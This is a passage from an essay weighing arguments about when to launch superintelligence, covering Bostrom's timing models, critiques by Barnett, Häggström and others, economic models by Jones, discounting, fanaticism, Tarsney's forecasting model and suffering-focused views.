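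#### The old and the young

Using an average also hides disagreements between people. By the same formula, someone with more than about a 2.7% chance of dying this year should want an immediate launch at 20% risk, while someone whose chance stayed at 0.5% a year should want to wait about 16 years. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier date than the young and healthy, and that people with miserable lives have less to lose from a gamble. He concludes that the best date moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

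One view he considers, which he calls the "full cup" view, would move it later. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. Superintelligence would then offer less to everyone, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. He suspects that the view is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

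### Hurry, then pause

Those models assume that developers could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's more elaborate model drops both assumptions and quantifies the "safety windfall" he expects after developers build the system but before they release it at full scale.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause before release is about nine months.

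If the decision-maker can also speed up the system's development, the best plan in this scenario is to build it at once instead of waiting five years, then pause for about 16 months before launch. The launch would still come 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. From the rates he gives, the launch risk would be about 10.5%, compared with 9.4% under the slower plan, so people would accept about one more percentage point of risk to launch four and a half years sooner. This is why he advises going quickly to the harbor and slowly to the berth.

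The plan depends on developers pausing. The risk at launch would be 20% if they rushed and released the system immediately, and 15.5% if they took the full five years and didn't pause. At the actual death rate, about 4% of people alive today would die during those five years, so rushing would gain nothing. The pause would also last 16 months, and Bostrom thinks any developer's current lead is only a few months, so the leader would probably need its rivals or a government to cooperate.

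Developers can do better than a fixed pause if they can learn how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, they start out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing its tests. These results assume that the people in charge would hold off launching if the system failed a test.

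#### What Bostrom leaves out

The paper covers only what Bostrom calls "mundane" considerations. It sets aside questions such as whether digital minds matter morally, which he regards as important but harder to handle. It also leaves the interests of future generations for later work. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he added that the later work "might never get done" and advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because pauses can fail in many ways.

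A total utilitarian can therefore accept every calculation in the paper and still want to wait for decades.

### A decade or a percentage point

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) rejects a ten-year delay in exchange for a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. He does so because, by his count, nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during the delay.

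Barnett's conclusion still holds with a lower estimate of deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. If the delay lowered extinction risk by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million lives in a population of eight billion, so it would lose nearly eight times as many lives as it saved. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten points, which would lose 62 million lives but save an expected 800 million.

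The annual loss rate for people alive today is about 0.8%, so under the break-even rule, each year of delay has to lower the risk of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is nearly eight million times the reduction of about one billionth that Bostrom's total utilitarian would require.

Counting lives makes sense if AI would give the people it saved as many extra years as everyone else. If it gave them only a little more time, years of life would be a better measure. If AI would have given each of the 620 million another five years, the delay loses about 3.1 billion years of life. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing 80 million people's remaining lives, which at 45 years each (the usual 40 plus the extra five) comes to 3.6 billion years. On those numbers, the ten-year delay is slightly worth it. Barnett's example therefore counts against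 delay only if AI would extend life substantially.

Barnett has a reason to expect large benefits from AI. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume that it would be extraordinarily capable, able, for example, to quickly invent molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells. Such an AI could probably also cure aging. This is a fair point against anyone who expects AI to be powerful enough to destroy us but unable to cure aging. It doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely, though, because the cure also requires the AI's goals to match ours.

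### Gambling with other people's lives

Bostrom notes in a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. One critic objects by asking whether we should kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, and the critic argues that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have children and carry on.

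Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models also account for risk aversion and other factors. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technological progress to continue, even when the expected consequences are the same.

The first part of the reply lowers the number but doesn't remove the problem. In the 20% example, an 18.6% chance of extinction still counts in the model as no worse than the certain death of 18.6% of people. The second part is stronger. Surgeons may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten, but they may not kill one patient to save nine. The main reason for this difference, however, is that patients agree to their operations.

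Nobody has asked the world's population to consent to building superintelligence, and the mathematician Olle Häggström makes consent central to his criticism in *Full speed ahead!*. He wants a solid majority to agree before anyone builds it, but he doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström calls the omission "shockingly elitist".

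A supporter of faster AI development could reply that a pause also puts people at risk without their consent, because a cancer patient might die waiting for a cure that others chose to delay. But most people judge it worse to expose someone to a new danger than to rescue them slowly from an old one. Bostrom relies on a similar distinction when he separates killing from allowing progress, so he can't easily dismiss it here.

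Häggström also criticizes the passage that restricts the paper to people alive today as a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish calculations that favor haste and then say they aren't his recommendations. He worries that policymakers and AI executives will use the calculations anyway. Verdon's use of the paper suggests that he is right to worry.

Bostrom defends his approach by saying that philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies without endorsing it. He thinks the person-affecting view may be part of a more complicated truth, but not the whole of it. He also points out that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which is even further from the way governments make decisions. This is a good defense of the project, but a weaker one of his unqualified claim that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence.

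### Wanting humanity to continue

The person-affecting view can be broader than these models make it. People alive today care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live, and many want humanity to continue after they die. A view that counts only effects on existing people could also count their hopes for the future.

Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, but only for those who are already alive. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

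Concern for later generations doesn't cancel in the same way. Most people would see it as a terrible loss if everyone became infertile tomorrow, even if everyone alive went on to live a happy life of normal length. In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom answered that governments in practice spend much more on the present population than on problems such as nuclear waste, and often leave debts to their successors. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right, and the difference matters because concern for later generations can change the results.

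One reader reran the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and took the latest launch date that this allowed. In the 20% example, with the death rate Bostrom used, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, and the launch risk falls from about 19% to 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the best date, so launching after five years instead of eight months would lower it by only about 2%.

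Other readers objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since a few people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad for people as a successful one would be good, the best wait in the example would grow from eight months to about seven years. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might also leave many people alive, which would favor a shorter wait.

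### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery analogy assumes that the patient has no other treatment. The LessWrong commenter DaystarEld complains that the paper models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will slow aging in the next few decades. DaystarEld also notes that the paper doesn't mention cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

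Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against aging would change the best date. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Those 50 years would then carry less risk of death than ten years do now. Even halving the death rate in his basic model lengthens the best wait in the 20% example from eight months to about six and a half years.

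Bostrom is less hopeful that the breakthrough will come. In his replies to readers, he says that progress against aging has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He thinks there is a decent chance that cryonics already works, but hardly anyone signs up for it.

None of this gives the probability DaystarEld asked for. The slow progress may also partly reflect a lack of effort. Kuruc and Manley argue that misconceptions and cognitive errors leave research on aging short of resources, and that slowing aging would bring enormous benefits on a wide range of ethical views. If they are right, aging research offers a way to save people alive today without risking extinction. It would save some of them directly, and the rest would lose less by waiting for safer AI.

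### Growth as the reward

AI might bring living people benefits other than longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against faster economic growth. In his model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

A simple version shows how the choice works. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for one more year is worthwhile as long as:

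value of a year of life ÷ value of a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ extinction risk = 10

Suppose a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer and each purchase matters less to them. The planner switches the AI off when the ratio reaches ten.

When the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a 33% chance that they don't. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, the planner stops after four and a half years, and the risk is about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, so the model can't be used to settle how much risk to take to get richer.

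If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much greater total risk, according to Bostrom's summary of Jones's work. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do. Someone who counts all years equally would accept up to a 50% chance of death to double their remaining lifespan, however little they cared about money. For people alive today, the strongest case for taking risks with AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

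Counting only living people can still justify a great deal of caution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

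The case for spending that much depends on whether the money would reduce the risk, but the calculation includes no future lives. Spending on safety also avoids the main objection to delay, since a larger budget for safety research doesn't by itself make sick people wait longer for a cure.

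## Discounting, tiny probabilities and unpredictable effects

Jones can justify spending on safety by counting only people alive today. Bostrom's comparison of speed with safety relies on people who might live a billion years from now, and many critics distrust any argument that gives such people so much weight. Most of their objections reduce the loss from delaying colonization as well as the loss from extinction, so they help accelerationists only if they reduce the loss from extinction more.

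### Counting later lives for less

Economists have good reasons to discount future money, because money can earn interest and people who will be richer than us would get less out of an extra dollar. Ord points out that neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. Someone with a pure time preference discounts wellbeing anyway.

At a rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so a delay pays when:

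Chance of survival with the delay ÷ chance without it > 1.01^(years of delay)

With discounting, a 1% proportional gain in the chance of survival, for example from 80% to 80.8%, justifies about one year of delay. A ten-year pause would have to raise the chance from 80% to about 88.4%. Without discounting, the same 1% gain justifies ten million years of delay on Bostrom's timescale.

Discounting therefore favors speed over safety, and the size of the effect depends on the rate. For *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers who had published on the subject what rate governments should use for effects more than a century away. The median answer for pure time preference was 0.075% a year, compared with 0.5% in an earlier survey of economists. Only 14 philosophers gave a number, while 180 economists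 did.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, with a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Pure time preference | Proportional gain in survival needed per year of delay | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 29 years |
| 0.075% (median philosopher) | 0.18% | 24 years |
| 0.5% (median economist) | 0.6% | 12 years |
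| 1% | 1.1% | 7 years |
| 3% | 3.1% | None |

These waits depend on the assumption that life after a successful launch is so much better than life today that the years before it hardly count. When the improvement is smaller, discounting can lengthen the wait, as it did in Bostrom's 2026 model.

The usual argument against pure time preference is that a person's date of birth has no more moral significance than their place of birth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone living two thousand years ago should have thought one death in their own time worse than 400 million deaths today. Ord also cites evidence that when people are asked about benefits to others, such as their children or future generations, they are roughly indifferent to the timing.

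Some economists defend discounting because they think governments should defer to people's preferences, including their impatience. Others argue that without discounting, an endless future has infinite value, which makes it impossible to compare policies. Ord avoids that problem by considering only futures that end, however late. He adds that discounting wouldn't always solve it, because value might grow as fast as the discount shrinks it.

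Partiality is a more appealing defense. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues thought it acceptable to give more weight to people who are "nearer and dearer to us". But such concern doesn't keep shrinking by a fixed percentage each year. A woman might care more about her grandchildren than about strangers in the year 10,000, yet have no reason to care more about those strangers than about strangers in the year 11,000. If all distant lives count a tenth as much as present ones, for example, the tenth cancels out of the break-even rule and matters only when we compare distant people with people alive today.

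Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case for putting the far future first would fail with even a modest pure time preference. So would the case for hurrying to reach distant galaxies. Suppose value grows with the volume of space that humanity has settled. At a discount rate of 1% a year, about 99% of the discounted value comes within a thousand years of the first launch, when no ship can be more than a thousand light years away. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide, so the galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach contribute almost nothing to the total.

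An accelerationist can use discounting to argue that each year of delay loses 1% of the future's value, but discounting also means that little of this value lies beyond the next few centuries. The loss could still be large if space settlement started soon and went quickly.

### When extra lives add less

Many people doubt that a galaxy with a trillion happy people is a thousand times better than one with a billion. If each extra life adds less value than the last, the result depends on whether that value falls with the number of people alive at one time or with the number who ever live.

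Suppose first that value levels off as the number of people alive at one time grows, so that humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and even a fully settled supercluster would produce only 2. A year's delay then loses 1 unit, while extinction loses 2 units a year for a billion years. The delay therefore loses half a billionth of the future's value, instead of Bostrom's one billionth. If a settled supercluster would produce only 1.1 units a year, the share falls to about a tenth of a billionth. The share is smaller because life on Earth already provides much of the value available, and that life continues during a delay but not after extinction.

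The effect is much stronger if value depends on how many people ever live. Suppose value approaches a ceiling and the first trillion lives get humanity halfway to it. The roughly 100 billion people born so far would have achieved about 9% of the maximum, so extinction now would lose the other 91%. A billion-year future with 10^30 lives would come extremely close to the ceiling even if it started late. A year's delay would lose 10^21 lives on Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, but only about 10^-27 of the maximum value.

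So diminishing value reduces both losses but favors safety over speed. The exception is a ceiling so low that past generations have nearly reached it. Extinction would then lose little, but an extra life today would also add little, which is a problem for anyone who wants faster AI in order to save patients. A ceiling on total lives also has the strange implication that saving a child now would become less important if archaeologists discovered that a trillion more people had lived in the distant past, even though nothing about the child had changed.

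Greaves and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion about risk aversion. Someone who dislikes gambling with total wellbeing has more reason to prevent catastrophes, and for them making the future slightly larger does little to make up for a risk of losing it entirely.

### Small chances of enormous gains

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people who could have been saved will die.

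Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a gamble with a tiny chance of winning once the prize is big enough. Many people take fanaticism as a sign that expected value, though sensible for everyday decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella, fails in such cases. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their argument.

It is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to a certain benefit. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that begins with a certain benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of success and a much larger prize. If each chance is 0.1% lower than the one before it, the chance falls from certainty to one in a trillion in about 27,600 steps. Someone who thinks each step is an improvement has to prefer the last gamble to the first. To reject the last gamble, they must accept that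 at some step no prize, however large, would make up for a minute drop in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept this "timid" and show that they lead to extreme caution in other cases.

We can make decisions about AI without settling these questions if the effects on risk are large enough. Driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a seat belt for the trip isn't considered fanatical. A policy that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing extinction, which is ten thousand times the driver's risk of death. Even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that survival led to an enormous future, the policy would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing that future about.

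An individual's donation has a much smaller effect. If $10 billion lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers it by one in 100 billion. Greaves and MacAskill struggle to find everyday decisions that depend on chances so small. Bostrom's claim that even the slightest effect on survival outweighs timing is open to the same objection, since it covers effects as small as one in a trillion.

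Ignoring tiny probabilities could occasionally favor faster AI development. Suppose a government ignores every chance below one in a million, and a ten-year pause would raise the chance of survival by one in ten million. Bostrom's rule supports the pause. The government would ignore the benefit but still count the lost starlight, because the delay is certain to waste it if humanity goes on to settle space. But this argument works only against pauses that barely improve the chance of survival. And if the chance of ever settling other galaxies is also too small to count, the government would ignore the lost starlight too.

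### Forecasting the far future

Barnett objects to forecasts of the far future, whatever their probabilities. Experts on housing policy have plenty of data but still disagree about a policy's effects over twenty or thirty years, so he doesn't believe anyone could know the effects of an AI policy over a billion years. He adds that nobody would accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would benefit people in the distant future. He concludes that we should judge AI policy by its short-term effects, the only ones we can forecast with any reliability.

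There is good evidence that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declined toward chance about five years out, though it stayed somewhat better than chance. Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that we can't tell whether our actions will do more good than harm in the long run. Even choosing when to go shopping can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later.

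Greaves and MacAskill answer that unpredictable effects cancel out in expectation, because an extra trip to the shops is as likely to lead to the birth of a saint as of a tyrant. They think work on AI safety is different because it is more likely to make AI safer than to make it more dangerous.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider a harder case, in which people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they couldn't have foreseen what science would do. We are probably missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can allow for unknown possibilities in our probabilities and still act on them. The medieval example is a strong warning against plans that depend on a detailed picture of a good society, but a weaker one against trying to survive, since that would have been good advice in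 1200 too.

#### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney measures how much unpredictability matters by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now.

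The second benefit lasts only until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, after which the earlier success no longer matters. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another species might have evolved to take its place. If these events happen at a rate of r per year, then:

Value of reducing the risk = p × sum over future years of (value of that year × e^(−r × years from now))

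Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, and "now" is the start of Tarsney's far future, a thousand years away. The last factor is the chance that no nullifying event has happened yet. It works like a discount rate based on uncertainty instead of impatience.

Tarsney deliberately chooses pessimistic numbers. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labor, so p, the resulting increase in the chance of survival, is one in 50 trillion. He also assumes that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people.

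With these numbers, reducing existential risk beats public health if r is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be far lower, below about one in 80 million a year. But that result depends heavily on the pessimistic inputs. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually produced a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the limit would rise to 0.6% a year.

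Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the inputs. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or lower. Those chances alone make risk reduction about 47 times as good as public health. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that future civilizations run vast numbers of simulated minds makes it more than 100 billion times as good.

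Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future holds if we simply maximize expected value, but that it may depend on minuscule probabilities. On some assumptions, the advantage comes from outcomes with a combined probability of around 10^-18. Governments deciding about AI have much better odds than Tarsney's donor. A change of one percentage point in the probability of survival is 500 billion times the change the donor's $1 million buys.

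#### How far ahead we need to see

Barnett's own example shows that a delay can be justified without forecasting very far ahead. He rejects a ten-year delay that would lower extinction risk by one percentage point, but during which about 620 million people would die. If AI would have given each of them 30 more years, the delay loses 18.6 billion years of life. Tarsney's cautious estimate is that life on Earth produces six billion good years of life annually, and one percent of that is 60 million. The delay therefore gains as many expected years of life as it loses if humanity, having survived, would last another 310 years on average. If AI would have given each person 1,400 more years, humanity would have to last about 14,500 years.

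Someone who gives future people full moral weight can therefore disagree with Barnett without forecasting events a billion years away or assuming that anyone leaves Earth. But they have to assume that the catastrophe leaves no civilization of comparable value behind, and Barnett disputes that assumption when the catastrophe is caused by AI.

The long-term effects of extinction are also unusually easy to predict, because an extinct species stays extinct. A tax reform's effects in the year 3000 are much harder to predict, because they depend on every government in between. Ord gives three reasons why the effects of existential catastrophes don't fade over time: the catastrophes could happen in our lifetimes, nobody could recover from them, and people acting together could prevent them. Tarsney likewise expects the benefits of preventing extinction to last longer than those of reforming institutions,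 because later generations can undo reforms.

The difficult part is forecasting whether a particular pause would lower the risk over the next decade or two. Barnett's skepticism is more reasonable about that forecast, and it does not depend on the size of the universe.

Unpredictability weakens the cosmic case for speed even more than the case for safety. Tarsney leaves speed-ups out of his model because being a year ahead isn't the kind of lasting condition he studies. Extinction is permanent, but a civilization that gets superintelligence a year early might later lose the year it gained in a dispute over who may settle which star.

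Present benefits are uncertain too. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, objected that people can't claim ignorance about the harms of AI while treating its benefits as guaranteed. New drugs take years to test and approve, however quickly an AI invents them. Barnett notes that more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given people MRI scanners, because the machines also needed new industries, such as helium liquefaction. His claim that AI will save nearly a billion people within a decade is much easier to check than a claim about the next billion years, but it is still a forecast about an unprecedented technology.

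### If the future is bad

The calculations so far assume that a surviving civilization is worth having. Bostrom thought this a modest assumption, but some philosophers reject it. David Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms a person. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On this view, an empty galaxy would be better than a populated one.

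Other suffering-focused views are less sweeping. Their supporters may agree that happiness is good but think that preventing suffering matters much more. They fear that settlers could take farmed animals to other planets, or run digital workers who feel pain and can't leave. A simple version is:

Value per year = happiness − w × suffering

The weight w measures how much more a unit of suffering counts than a unit of happiness. If a settled galaxy held a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, its value would be positive when w is 1 and negative when w is more than 100. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, so almost every large civilization would be bad.

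If the expected value per year is negative, the break-even rule reverses. Delaying colonization prevents harm instead of losing value, so there is no astronomical waste to justify hurrying. Survival also becomes bad on a cosmic scale, which removes Bostrom's reason for putting safety first. Someone with this view doesn't have to welcome extinction, since killing eight billion people would cause enormous suffering and violate their rights.

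Critics reply that the strictest suffering-focused views have an absurd implication: a painless end to all life would be better than a wonderful future in which one person had a headache. Most people accept some pain for a good life, which suggests that happiness can compensate for at least ordinary suffering. It is less clear that one person's happiness can make up for another's torture, and milder suffering-focused views rely on such cases. Critics can also point out that much of today's suffering comes from disease, poverty and ignorance, which an advanced civilization would be better able to remove. Factory farming is the obvious counterexample, because technology has made it easier to cause suffering on a large scale.

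Civilizations might also drift between good and bad, so that the value of survival averages out close to zero. Tarsney thinks this idea deserves study but doubts that the good and the bad would balance almost exactly. If they did, delay and extinction would both lose almost no value in the long run.

A pessimist still has reason to care how AI turns out. As Greaves and MacAskill note, an AI that took over would leave a long-lasting civilization whether or not it was kind, so making it kinder would be worthwhile even if that civilization would otherwise be worse than an empty universe. If delay gives people time to do that, a pessimist should support it more readily than Bostrom does, because a pessimist doesn't think waiting wastes anything of value. The main drawback would be present suffering that AI could have relieved sooner.

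### What accelerationists give up

An accelerationist who rejects astronomical numbers for any of these reasons can't also cite the lives lost to each second of delay. If the next billion years are unpredictable, so is whether building AI sooner will fill more galaxies. Delaying the existence of trillions of possible people also matters little if those people count for little. Barnett accepts this and argues from medicine and prosperity instead, so his position is more consistent than the shrinking-universe argument.

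Arguing from present benefits makes the comparison much closer, but the accelerationist still has to show that a given delay would harm present people more than it protected them.

Partial doubt about total utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the reversal. Suppose someone gives the theory only a 10% chance of being right, and treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty by maximizing expected value. Tarsney notes that the astronomical stakes would then tend to outweigh every other moral view, since a tenth of an astronomical number is still astronomical. Many philosophers reject this way of handling moral uncertainty, partly because it looks fanatical. But an accelerationist who uses it to count the loss from delay must also count the much larger loss from extinction. Both losses are multiplied by the same 10%, so the comparison between them doesn't change.
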